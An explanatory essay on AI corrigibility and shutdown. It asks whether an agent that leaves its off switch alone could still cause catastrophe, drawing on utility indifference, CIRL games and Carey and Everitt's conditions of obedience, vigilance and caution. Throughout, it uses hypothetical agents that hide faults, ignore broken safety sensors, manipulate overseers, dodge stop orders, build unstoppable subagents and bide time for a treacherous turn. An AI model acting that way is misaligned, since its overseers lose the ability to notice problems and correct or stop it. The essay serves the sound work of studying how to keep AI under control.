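# Whether an incorrigible AI agent that does not resist shutdown would still be likely to cause catastrophe

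## The off switch and why it matters to arguments about AI risk

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, observing the result of each action before taking the next. The people who run one usually keep some way of halting it, such as a power switch, a command that ends its process, or the ability to remove its access to computers and accounts. "Off switch" here means any of these. It matters to arguments about AI risk because it looks like the simplest safeguard. In a 1951 radio address quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing pictured people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

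Many researchers and philosophers worry that a very capable agent with the wrong goal could cause human extinction or something comparably final. A common objection is that its operators could switch it off. The standard reply is that a capable agent would stop them. Omohundro (2009), in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. People may expect to unplug the robot if it behaves badly, but an unplugged robot can't play chess, so a robot that chooses whatever actions best serve its chess will act to stay plugged in.

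The reply draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) described such tendencies as "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) later gave the thesis its name. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the part about survival as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it places no value on its own existence.

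Some who doubted the reply held that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programmed self-preservation into it, and Russell's line is meant to answer them. Others accept the reasoning but look for exceptions. Russell claims only that it holds for "more or less" any definite objective, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) takes up that qualification by exploring an agent whose main goal is its own shutdown. Researchers still disagree about how far theorems and experiments support the prediction that an AI would resist shutdown.

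In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes the prediction that agents will resist shutdown as a reply to an objection. The objection is that people could shut down a malfunctioning agent, and defenders of the risk argument reply that it is difficult to design a competent agent that will let them. Thorstad argues that this reply is not well enough supported, because survival might serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together, and the catastrophe in question would badly damage many goals.

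Even if Thorstad is right, or engineers learn to build agents that never resist shutdown, the objection that "we could switch it off" could still fail, because it depends on people as well as the machine. Conitzer observes that shutdown on human orders works well only if people can judge when an AI should stop and then act on that judgment.

### The four criteria of corrigibility

Resistance to shutdown is one failing among several that researchers group under the word "incorrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They require at least the following:

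1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

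Only part of the first criterion is directly about resisting shutdown. The criterion also covers alteration, and it covers helping with shutdown or alteration as well as tolerating them. Thorstad similarly confines his paper to problems close to the first criterion and sets aside deception, repair and preservation.

An agent can fail the other criteria with or without resisting shutdown. Lying to its operators so that they don't press the button is active resistance, meaning action taken to prevent, delay or undo the agent's own shutdown. But an agent might also lie about a product's test results because good results bring in orders. It might ignore a broken alarm because a working alarm contributes nothing to its goal, or start a second program with no stop button because that program does useful work. The agent is not acting to keep itself running in these last three cases. An agent that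 lacks any of the four properties is incorrigible, whether or not it resists shutdown. A non-resisting agent is an incorrigible agent that shows no active resistance.

How much a corrigible agent must do beyond not interfering with its shutdown is not fully settled. Robert Miles suggested the word, and one researcher complains in a comment thread on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, that its meanings have since drifted far apart. The Alignment Forum's entry on corrigibility treats non-interference as central. It describes active help, such as rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button, as a stronger form that people might not want, since they might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown. An agent that didn't repair a broken button could still count as corrigible by that standard, but the 2015 criteria require it to repair the button or at least report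 the breakage. Even the narrower standard requires more than leaving the switch alone. In Arbital's version of the entry, a corrigible agent does not obscure its thought processes from its operators, and it either keeps the agents it builds corrigible or has no preference for building any.

Shutdown became the famous case partly because it is easy to model. Soares and colleagues call it "a brute form of correction" and say they studied it as a small formal example, with no plan to attach literal buttons to real agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the four people who wrote that paper, now somewhat regret the emphasis. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the problem was really about an agent that lets people revise its preferences, and that a name like "preference-learning problem" would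 have been better.

If an agent reliably stops on command, people can halt it and rewrite it, but the off switch doesn't show them what needs rewriting. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why that matters in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, on Astral Codex Ten. He expects training to leave an agent with a jumble of goals that are acceptable in situations resembling its training and unreliable elsewhere. Developers would then search for situations where the agent behaves badly, partly by staging temptations, and train away each fault they find. An agent could defeat this plan without resisting shutdown, either by hiding its faults or by making developers believe the retraining had worked when it had not.

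### A production agent that leaves its switch alone

If an agent leaves its off switch alone but fails one or more of the other criteria, is catastrophe still likely? A company that makes an industrial solvent might put an agent in charge of production with a single instruction, to maximise output. The agent buys raw materials, schedules the plants, negotiates with suppliers, writes software and hires contractors. The directors want a lot of solvent, but they also want clean water downstream, lawful contracts and a company that still has customers in ten years, all of which they left out of the instruction. The agent therefore has a misaligned goal, one that differs from what its operators want in ways that matter to the outcome.

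A button on the operations desk stops the agent at once. The agent never blocks the button, copies itself to survive shutdown, or pleads or bargains with anyone about to press it. But it also never volunteers that something is going wrong. Suppose a sensor on a waste pipe fails, and the plant runs faster because the alarm no longer interrupts it. The agent neither repairs the sensor nor mentions it. This breaks the requirement to repair safety measures or report their failure, so the agent is incorrigible even though it has done nothing to protect itself from shutdown.

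The risk depends heavily on how capable this agent is. With the abilities of a competent plant manager, it could do roughly as much damage as a negligent plant manager can. The question is hardest for the agents in the classic arguments, which are far more capable than any person and could invent processes and strategies that nobody at the company would think of.

Removing such an agent's resistance to shutdown takes away one convergent means to its goal but leaves others in place. Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would steal resources as well as resist being turned off. Bostrom's paper argues that an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.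 The first danger largely disappears for the production agent, because although people who can shut it down threaten its output, by assumption it does nothing about them. The second remains, because the agent can use land, energy and raw materials to make more solvent. The footnote does not establish whether an agent would take these resources on a ruinous scale.

The assumption is also a large concession to people who trust the off switch, because the directors are free to stop the production agent at any point in any plan. Soares and colleagues say that when someone discovers a bug in the AI systems of their day, people can simply stop the system and modify it as they like. They feared that more capable systems would lose this property. The production agent keeps it at any level of capability, so the agent will not stop the directors if they discover what is wrong and decide to act.

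### What "likely" and "catastrophe" mean

One coherent story is enough to show that the production agent could cause a catastrophe. For example, it might develop a cheaper process with a lethal by-product that spreads around the world before anyone traces the source. Such stories aren't hard to write, and we can't use them to estimate how often events would go that way.

The claim that catastrophe is not ruled out is slightly stronger, because it means that no argument or body of evidence excludes catastrophe. Bostrom reaches this kind of conclusion in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he writes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence with a goal like calculating pi would limit its activities to spare human interests. That is a good reason not to assume safety without argument, but it doesn't assign a probability to catastrophe.

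Here, "likely" means more probable than not, given that such an agent exists and people use it. An argument that catastrophe is likely needs premises about what the agent would do, how soon people would notice, and whether stopping it would still help. Thorstad's criticism of the argument from survival shows how easily such premises are left out. He points out that the thesis that survival helps with many goals is modest. Concluding that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in situations where their acts would lead to catastrophe requires strong assumptions about which goals the agents have and how much weight each carries. An argument for catastrophe without resistance needs the same kind of detail. So does the claim that a working switch makes catastrophe unlikely, because we can know that a switch is easy to use without knowing how often people would use it in time. A risk can also be unacceptable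 without being likely. Few people would accept a one-in-fifty chance of human extinction in exchange for the agent's work.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to prematurely wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe, here shortened to "catastrophe", is the event itself, either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Besides extinction, Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form with little or no value.

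Very great harm can fall short of this standard. If waste from the solvent plants poisoned a river basin and killed thousands of people, it would rank with the worst industrial accidents but would not destroy humanity's prospects. Even a worldwide collapse might not qualify. The entry *Existential catastrophe* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible. It calls a global but reversible collapse a "global catastrophe".

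The distinction matters because nobody has observed an existential catastrophe caused by AI, only smaller events. Thorstad notes that in a leading experiment on shutdown resistance, the models' task involved no significant harm of any kind, let alone an existential catastrophe. Small cases can still show that an agent conceals a fault when concealment serves its goal, or that operators take days to notice, and either fact would matter in a larger case. They are much weaker evidence of how often the worst outcome would follow. They can also be falsely reassuring, because when people stop an agent late and then repair the damage, they have shown only that this particular damage was repairable.

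## What it means to be incorrigible without resisting

A non-resisting agent is incorrigible but never acts in order to prevent, delay or undo its own shutdown. Cutting the wire to the stop button would prevent shutdown, tying up the operators with invented questions would delay it, and arranging for another machine to restart the agent would undo it. The definition needs the words "in order to" because ordinary work also changes an agent's chance of being switched off. The solvent company's production agent isn't resisting when it does its job well, even though good work gives the directors less reason to stop it.

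The definition of non-resisting covers only shutdown. An agent might block people from editing its goal while it runs, but let them halt it at any moment and then edit whatever they like. That agent is non-resisting, but it is still incorrigible because the first criterion covers alteration. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. An agent could meet all of these conditions and still be dishonest about its work.

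### Why an agent might leave its switch alone

An AI might not resist shutdown because it is indifferent to it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI rigged with explosives and a person ready to detonate them if it turns against people. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first have to deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person. An indifferent AI would consider being destroyed no worse than defecting successfully. Armstrong expected that if it defected, it would leave the explosives alone, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. Indifference changes how the AI treats the detonator but not its reasons for defecting.

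An agent that is indifferent to shutdown is different from one that wants to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such an agent wouldn't resist either, but it might have a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

Some agents might not represent shutdown. If an agent's model of the world contains factories, prices and customers but nothing that stands for its own process ending, then no plan it considers can include protecting that process. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a similar case, a simulated agent whose goal lies outside the simulated universe, where no event can alter it. The agent is superintelligent within its universe but uses no resources to protect its goal. An agent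 that did not represent shutdown would also not respond to a stop command, so people would have to end its process from outside.

An agent may also lack the means to resist. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot damage or block its emergency switch. This kind of restraint lasts only while the agent lacks the means, and Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

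Finally, an agent may follow a fixed rule to stop when told, even when stopping works against its goal. The rule applies only once the order arrives, so the agent may still have a reason to prevent the order from being given. The agent is non-resisting only if it also leaves people free to give the order.

An agent that bides its time can look like any of these. Bostrom calls this danger the "treacherous turn", in which an agent pursues the goal its programmers intended until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and then pursues its own. Before the turn, it may behave just like an agent that is too weak to resist, but it behaves well so that people will leave it running until they can no longer stop it. It counts as a resisting agent from the beginning because it is acting to prevent shutdown, even if it has never interfered with an off switch.

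### Obeying an order and tolerating a power cut

People can stop an agent by commanding it to shut down and relying on it to comply, or by cutting its power without its cooperation. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates these in a formal model. The model has separate variables for the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey, and whether the agent and all its subagents have shut down. A subagent is another agent or program that the agent starts, and it may keep running after the agent stops. When people cut the power, the request causes shutdown directly, whatever the agent decides. The model also allows for an agent that decides to obey but can't shut everything down because it earlier created subagents that ignore the order.

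An agent that doesn't resist shutdown can still be disobedient. It might receive a stop command and keep working, but do nothing to prevent a technician from cutting its power at the circuit breaker. That is quick if the agent runs on one computer, but if it runs on rented machines in several countries, finding and cutting every power supply could take much longer than sending a command.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an agent built to learn what people want could ignore a stop order. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to serve a person's preferences without fully knowing them, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that such a machine can have a reason to accept being switched off, because a rational person would switch it off only if it was about to do something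 unwanted. Carey asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the formula that connects preferences to scores.

In Carey's game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point to the human and a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 points or minus 50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. One machine in ten has a sign error in its formula, so it scores the disastrous result as plus 54. The faulty machine always takes the gamble, because it scores both results above 1. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, and these losses average 2.5 points per game. Since no game is worth more than 2 points to them, their average score is negative whatever orders they give.

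Carey then gave the machine the option of shutting down partway through the gamble, and the average was still negative. A stop order can teach the faulty machine about the human's preference, but the machine ignores the order because it doesn't question its formula, under which carrying on is better whatever the preference is.

A fixed rule to stop on command raised the average score to 0.9. The human can first order the safe action, which a sound machine carries out for 1 point. A faulty machine heads for the gamble anyway, and the human then orders it to stop, for 0 points. Carey next added a route to the gamble that bypassed the place where the machine could receive the stop order. The faulty machine took that route, because the rule applied only if the order arrived, and the average turned negative again. The machine that ignores the order is non-resisting because it does nothing to keep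 people from stopping it by other means, while the machine that takes the detour to escape the order is resisting, even though it has never disobeyed one.

### How utility indifference works

Utility indifference is a method for producing an agent like the one Armstrong imagined beside the detonator. A utility function scores every outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. If someone shuts the agent down, the method gives it the score it would have expected if nobody had. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an agent that has an incentive to keep its shutdown switch working, but no incentive to prevent people from pressing it or to cause them to press it.

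Soares and colleagues studied the method in a model with three steps. The agent acts, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One scoring rule covers normal work and another rewards shutting down. The simplest design gives a fixed score for shutdown. If that score is too low, the agent will accept some loss to keep the button unpressed. If it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Even a perfectly balanced score would not stay balanced, because an agent that won the lottery, for example, would expect more from continuing and so gain a reason to avoid shutdown.

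The remedy is a payment that changes with the agent's prospects. For each first action that the agent might take, the designers define:

*compensation = expected normal score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does*

If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives enough on top of its shutdown score to make its expected total the same as if no one had pressed it.

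Suppose the production agent expects 100 points from normal running and 0 from shutdown, and there is a 50% chance that the directors will press the button. It could give up 2 points to prepare a misleading report that cuts the chance to 10%. Without compensation, honesty is worth 50 points on average and the misleading report is worth 88.2 (90% of 98). With compensation, honesty is worth 100 points whether or not the directors press the button, and the misleading report is worth 98, so the agent has no reason to prepare it. If the directors then press the button, the agent's earlier action has already fixed the compensation, so it does best by following the shutdown rule and stopping.

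Holtman tested a version of this in a simulated car factory. The agent scores 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that makes each new petrol car worth minus 2. People press it after the sixth of 25 steps unless the agent lobbies them to delay. Lobbying uses the resources for one of the ten cars the agent can make in a step. Without compensation, the agent lobbied, and with enough influence it kept people from pressing the button at all. With compensation, it never lobbied, however much influence it had.

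### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues prove that, before the button is pressed, the compensated agent chooses exactly as it would if it had only its normal goal and believed that nobody would ever press the button. The agent therefore has no reason to keep the button working. Repairing it would take effort and would help only if someone pressed it, a possibility the agent ignores when planning. The agent might even take the button apart for spare parts, a danger that Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, lists among the remaining concerns.

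The agent has the same blind spot when it builds subagents. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that halts the machines on a shutdown command might lead to a normal score of 100, and slightly simpler software that never halts them might lead to 101. The shutdown rule might penalize the simpler software by 1,000 points, but the compensation makes up for the whole loss, so the agent expects 101 points from the simpler software even if someone presses the button. The agent would choose that software for any gain in normal work, however small, no matter how large the penalty under the shutdown rule.

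In another example from that paper, the agent scores 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, because this raises the average to 10. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. Similarly, if its programmers tend to shut it down after events that it counts as very good news, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency in them. This is active resistance, so a design meant to produce indifference can, in some circumstances, make the agent resist.

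Carey and Everitt describe a repaired version called causal indifference. The agent plans both for receiving the shutdown order and for not receiving it, and ignores its own influence on which happens. It therefore has a reason to preserve its ability to shut down and to avoid building subagents that can't be shut down, but it still has no reason to keep people properly informed. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly criticises the original method for failing to ensure honesty. An agent built by the repaired method could keep its off switch working and obey it, yet leave its operators unaware of reasons to use it.

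### Meeting every formal requirement

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a utility function that would solve their shutdown problem:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause the press.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
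5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

This list is narrower than the four criteria of corrigibility. It doesn't require the agent to be honest in general, or to repair a shutdown button that breaks by accident.

Holtman found another omission in the car factory. In one simulation, a physical process would destroy the agent's ability to make electric cars at the tenth step unless the agent stopped it early on, which meant making one car fewer. The compensated agent didn't stop the process, because electric cars would become the better choice only after the button press, and its plans left out the press. When people pressed the button, the agent switched to electric cars as instructed, but a few steps later it could make nothing useful. Holtman added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the equipment it needs to do what people want after the press, and enforced it with a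 large penalty.

Holtman presents the resulting design as meeting all six requirements under certain assumptions about the agent's universe. But the revised version of the paper mentions an agent, worked out in a later paper, that provably satisfies every requirement considered and is still "less corrigible than we would ideally like".

Other results from the factory show how such a gap can arise. In one run, the agent can pause production to improve the petrol assembly line. It does so in the last step before people press the button, and never uses the improvement. The agent meets the fifth requirement, since it does not try to avoid the press and pursues its normal goal until then. But people who were about to give up petrol cars would have wanted it to save the money. The fourth requirement is also less secure than it looks. If the agent sets up a subagent that makes only petrol engines,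 it has no reason under the scoring rule to include a stop function, because the rule counts finished cars. Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will want to keep control of their subagents for reasons of their own.

### Telling resistance from side effects

Carey and Everitt observe that corrigibility is partly about what an agent attempts, so a direct formal definition would probably need an account of intention. They define their own version by behaviour, which is easier to test. Active resistance depends on purpose, which is hard to see from outside. In many hard cases, it helps to ask whether the agent would still act this way if the act had no effect on its chance of being shut down. If it would, the act serves some other purpose, and otherwise the agent is resisting.

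One of Carey's games shows the difference. A machine is fully compensated for being shut down, but it can bypass the button that would deliver the order. It leaves the button alone if bypassing it would make the machine slightly worse off, but bypasses it if that would make the machine slightly better off, perhaps because it can use the button's hardware for something else. Since such a small gain or loss decides its choice, the machine isn't resisting shutdown by this test. But its operators still lose the use of the button, so an agent that doesn't resist can still leave people without a convenient way to stop it.

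An agent that is converting files finds a script that will switch off its computer before the job is done, and deletes it. If the script matters to the job only because it would stop the agent, deleting it is active resistance, even if the agent cares only about the files. In that case, the agent would have no reason to delete the script if doing so didn't affect the shutdown. But if the script also locks the files, the agent might delete it to get at them, even with a technician about to shut the computer down anyway. Compensating the agent for shutdown doesn't remove this second motive. In Holtman's factory, a compensated agent left the shutdown button alone when disabling it would cut that step's production by 1%, but was willing to disable it when doing so would raise production by 1%.

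An agent that copies its own program to a second server may be guarding against disk failure, or it may be preparing to undo a shutdown. To tell which, we can ask whether it would still make the copies if the operators' stop command halted all of them too. An agent guarding against disk failure still would. If the agent instead stopped making copies, or moved them to where the command couldn't reach, it was preparing to undo a shutdown.

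Carey and Everitt point out that even an obedient agent can avoid shutdown by making itself so useful that switching it off would do serious damage, and they exclude this with a separate condition, caution. The production agent might take over purchasing, payroll and scheduling because one system runs faster than three. It isn't resisting, because it would do this even if the takeover had no effect on the directors' willingness to stop it, although they may now dread shutting it down. It would be resisting if it kept the only copy of the plant's passwords, with no benefit to output, solely because losing them would make a shutdown more damaging.

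An agent can withhold bad news without resisting shutdown. The production agent doesn't report the broken waste-pipe sensor because it wants to keep output up. It would stay quiet even if the directors couldn't shut it down, so it isn't resisting. An agent that reported every fault except those serious enough to make the directors shut it down would be resisting. In both cases, the directors might not know about the broken sensor.

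The test can miss a motive when an agent has two. Suppose an agent deletes a script both to free disk space and to stay running. It might have deleted the script for the space alone, in which case it would pass the test despite also wanting to stay running. To detect the second motive, investigators would also have to take away the benefit of the extra space and see whether the agent still deleted the script. Sometimes the two motives can't be separated even in principle, as in Carey and Everitt's main example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Every extra minute of conversation both serves the chatbot's goal and postpones its shutdown.

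*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a borderline case, a 100-round game in which a machine proposes actions and a person can approve them or tell it to shut off. The machine proposes something harmful in the first round, and the person tells it to shut off. The machine correctly concludes that the proposal was bad and drops it, but it might suggest something better in the remaining 99 rounds, so it sits idle until the next round and tries again. Carey's faulty machine ignored its shutdown order because the forbidden action itself scored well. Idling scores nothing, and its only benefit is that the machine is still running a round later, so it counts as resistance under the test. The resistance is very mild because the machine abandons the harmful plan and does nothing to obstruct a power cut. The post therefore suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. As a fix, it proposes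 letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut off". A person who wants a better proposal can then ask for one, and the machine no longer has a reason to ignore a real order to shut off.

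## What an off switch needs besides an obedient agent

An agent that always shuts down when ordered to, and never tries to influence whether the order comes, can still do great harm if nobody gives the order or if shutting it down would also be harmful. Carey and Everitt add two conditions to obedience, vigilance in the human and caution in the agent, and prove that the three together protect the human from harm on average.

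### A model of one decision to stop

The model has five main variables, in this order:

1. *D1* is the agent's first decision, which stands for everything it does before the human chooses whether to stop it.
2. *H* is the human's order, where *H = 0* means "shut down".
3. *D2* is the agent's second decision, whether to obey.
4. *S* records whether the agent has shut down, where *S = 0* means that the agent and all its subagents have stopped.
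5. *U* is a number for how well things turn out for the human.

*U* is zero for the worst outcome the human would find acceptable, and an agent is "beneficial" if the average value of *U* is at least zero. The model contains only one order, but Carey and Everitt treat it as one moment in a longer relationship in which the human could stop the agent at any time.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot whose goal is to have long conversations. Half of its users gain 1 point from talking to it, the other half lose 1 point, and a user who shuts it down gets 0. If the chatbot is honest and obedient, the users it would harm shut it down, and the average user gains half a point. The chatbot can also manipulate users, which in this simple model reverses their orders, so the users it would benefit shut it down and the users it harms keep talking. If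 it manipulates users and then obeys every order, the average user loses half a point.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if it is certain to shut down when someone orders it to:

*P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1*

The "do" means that we imagine imposing the order from outside, so the condition also covers orders the human would never give. Carey and Everitt describe a weaker version that covers only orders people actually give, which an agent could meet simply because nobody ever told it to stop.

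Vigilance is a condition on the human. It requires them to order shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent continue is worse on average than stopping it:

*if E[U | observations] < E[U if stopped | observations], then H = 0*

Here *E* means the expected (average) value. A vigilant human may order shutdown when there is no need. Someone who always orders shutdown is vigilant, although they get no work out of the agent. Better information lets people be vigilant with fewer unnecessary shutdowns. The averages depend on what the agent does, not on what the human believes it does. Suppose the solvent company's production agent sends a cheerful report whether or not its waste is poisoning the river, and the average outcome when it sends one is bad. Directors who believe the report and leave the agent running are not vigilant, even if their decision looked reasonable.

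Caution requires that shutting the agent down is acceptable on average:

*E[U if stopped] ≥ 0*

This closes the loophole in which an agent makes itself indispensable. Because the condition uses an average, an agent could meet it even if shutdown would be harmful in rare circumstances.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They stress that this property depends on both the agent and the particular human. An agent that has it under an attentive overseer could lose it under a careless one.

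A shutdown-instructable agent can still be incorrigible. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The manipulation breaks one of the four criteria of corrigibility, but a vigilant human has no need to stop the agent, because letting it continue does more good than harm overall. Incorrigibility therefore defeats the off switch only when it undermines obedience, vigilance or caution. An agent can do that by not reporting a broken alarm, because the directors then lack a reason to act.

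### Why the three conditions are enough

We can see why the three conditions protect the human by dividing everything the human might observe into cases where stopping the agent is better on average and cases where continuing is at least as good.

Where stopping is better, a vigilant human gives the order and an obedient agent shuts down, so the human gets exactly the result of stopping. Where continuing is at least as good, the human does no worse than they would by stopping, whether or not they let the agent run. Taking all the cases together, the human does at least as well as if they had always stopped the agent. Caution means that always stopping it would have been acceptable, so:

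*E[U] ≥ E[U if stopped] ≥ 0*

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goal. Even if the agent wanted to fill the world with solvent, the result would hold as long as the three conditions did. This is a strong point in favour of off switches, because people don't have to get the goal right.

However, the result concerns averages, so an agent could be beneficial on average and still carry a small chance of disaster if its other possible outcomes were good enough to make up for it. Carey and Everitt assume that *U* already reflects how strongly people want to avoid risks. To rule out gambling with human survival, *U* would have to give extinction an extremely low score.

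### When nobody gives the order

Suppose the production agent moves its plants to a new process. There is a 90% chance that all goes well, which is worth 1 point to the directors, and a 10% chance that the waste poisons the local water, which costs them 100 points. Stopping the agent is worth 0. The average value of letting it continue is:

*0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1*

The directors should stop the agent. It would obey at once, and stopping would do no damage. But they see a process that usually works and no sign of trouble, so they never give the order and lose 9.1 points on average.

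Vigilant directors who can't tell the good case from the bad one should stop the process every time, which would bring the average up to 0. If a sensor on the waste pipe showed them which case they were in, they could stop only the bad one and average 0.9 points. If they catch only a share *q* of the bad cases, the average is *0.9 − 10 × (1 − q)*. This is zero when *q* is 0.91, so the process is worth running only if they catch more than 91% of the bad cases.

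Carey and Everitt give an example in which an agent obeys every order it receives, but its overseer would have done better to shut it down. The agent is designed with utility indifference, the method that compensates an agent for being shut down. It manipulates the overseer because doing so raises its normal score even if no shutdown order is coming, so it isn't resisting shutdown. As a side effect, the overseer sometimes fails to order a shutdown that they would have wanted and loses 4 points. On average, the overseer scores minus a quarter of a point. Causal indifference, the repaired version of the method, leads to the same behaviour.

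Carey and Everitt suggest several ways to help people stay vigilant. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, developers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, and tools that examine an AI's internal workings might detect lies. A year later, Carey wrote that the field still needed a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and especially of how to give an AI an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

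Even an attentive overseer may act too late. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that lead an agent to accept changes to them at any time, but warns that such an agent may do significant damage before anyone asks for a change.

### When stopping is harmful too

Suppose an agent runs a region's electricity network, which is one of Carey and Everitt's examples of a system that could be dangerous to switch off directly. The agent manages the network badly, and letting it continue will do 40 points of harm to the region. Nobody else now knows how to balance the supply, so switching the agent off would cause blackouts that do 50 points of harm. A vigilant overseer who understands all this can let the agent continue, because that does less harm. The region is then still harmed, even though the agent is obedient and the overseer has made no mistake.

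If the agent had kept a trained crew ready to take over, stopping it might have caused no loss, and the overseer would have saved 40 points by giving the order. The agent might have dismissed the crew only to save money.

Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 shows that people can have a kind of control over this agent and still be badly off. The theorem concerns "non-obstruction", an idea from the AI researcher Alexander Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if, after any change in what people wanted, they would still do at least as well with it as by shutting it down. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason to want corrigible agents, and another researcher, Michael Dennis, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

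The theorem partly confirms Dennis's suggestion. It covers only changes of mind that leave people as vigilant as before. An agent is non-obstructive for every such change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

The theorem leaves out caution because non-obstruction compares running the agent with shutting it down now, and not with a world in which people never came to depend on it. The agent running the electricity network passes this comparison because people lose 40 points if it keeps running and 50 if it is shut down. In the earlier proof, non-obstruction means that *E[U] ≥ E[U if stopped]*, but only caution adds that *E[U if stopped]* is at least zero.

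### What follows if a condition fails

Carey and Everitt warn that any weaker requirements would not guarantee that people have proper control. If the human's vigilance could lapse even once, then in some situations they could be harmed by failing to stop the agent.

The proof uses an agent whose overseer might fail to order a necessary shutdown, and it assumes that the human cares enormously about that failure. If the assumed penalty is large enough, the average result falls below any chosen level. This shows that safety is no longer guaranteed, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, because it doesn't establish that the penalty is realistic or that the lapse is common.

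If the solvent plant's directors catch 95% of the bad cases, the proof no longer applies, because it requires perfect vigilance, but their average result is still 0.4 points above zero. If they never catch a bad case, the average falls to −9.1 points, yet the water is poisoned only one time in ten, so a large expected loss can come from an unlikely disaster. The harm may also be trivial, since the chatbot in Carey and Everitt's example can push *U* below zero by wasting someone's evening.

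Carey acknowledges that his incentive theorems can show whether an incentive is present but not how strong it is, and many behaviours that matter for safety depend on that strength.

The conditions are also hard to check. Vigilance and caution both depend on what people really want, and if engineers could write that down, they could give it to the agent as its goal. Existing methods try to approximate caution without this knowledge, for example by rewarding agents for actions with small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of perfect vigilance, and leave open how much vigilance is enough for safety in practice.

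### How the MTAIR project models an incorrigible system

To estimate how likely catastrophe is, we need to know how often people would fail to stop an agent. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) offers a framework for thinking about this, a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from AI. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The project's software can combine people's probability estimates.

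The model is about high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful mental work. Such AI ends up misaligned in the model only if someone builds it, nobody finds a way to align it in advance, and people can't correct its behaviour as they go. If the system is corrigible, people can expect to deal with dangerous behaviour as it appears. If it is incorrigible, the risk that they fail to catch and stop it depends on two factors:

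- how visible the misbehaviour is, since people are less likely to notice it if the system is deceptive or seeks influence over them
- how fast AI is progressing, since fast progress leaves people less time to catch and correct misbehaviour while the system becomes more capable.

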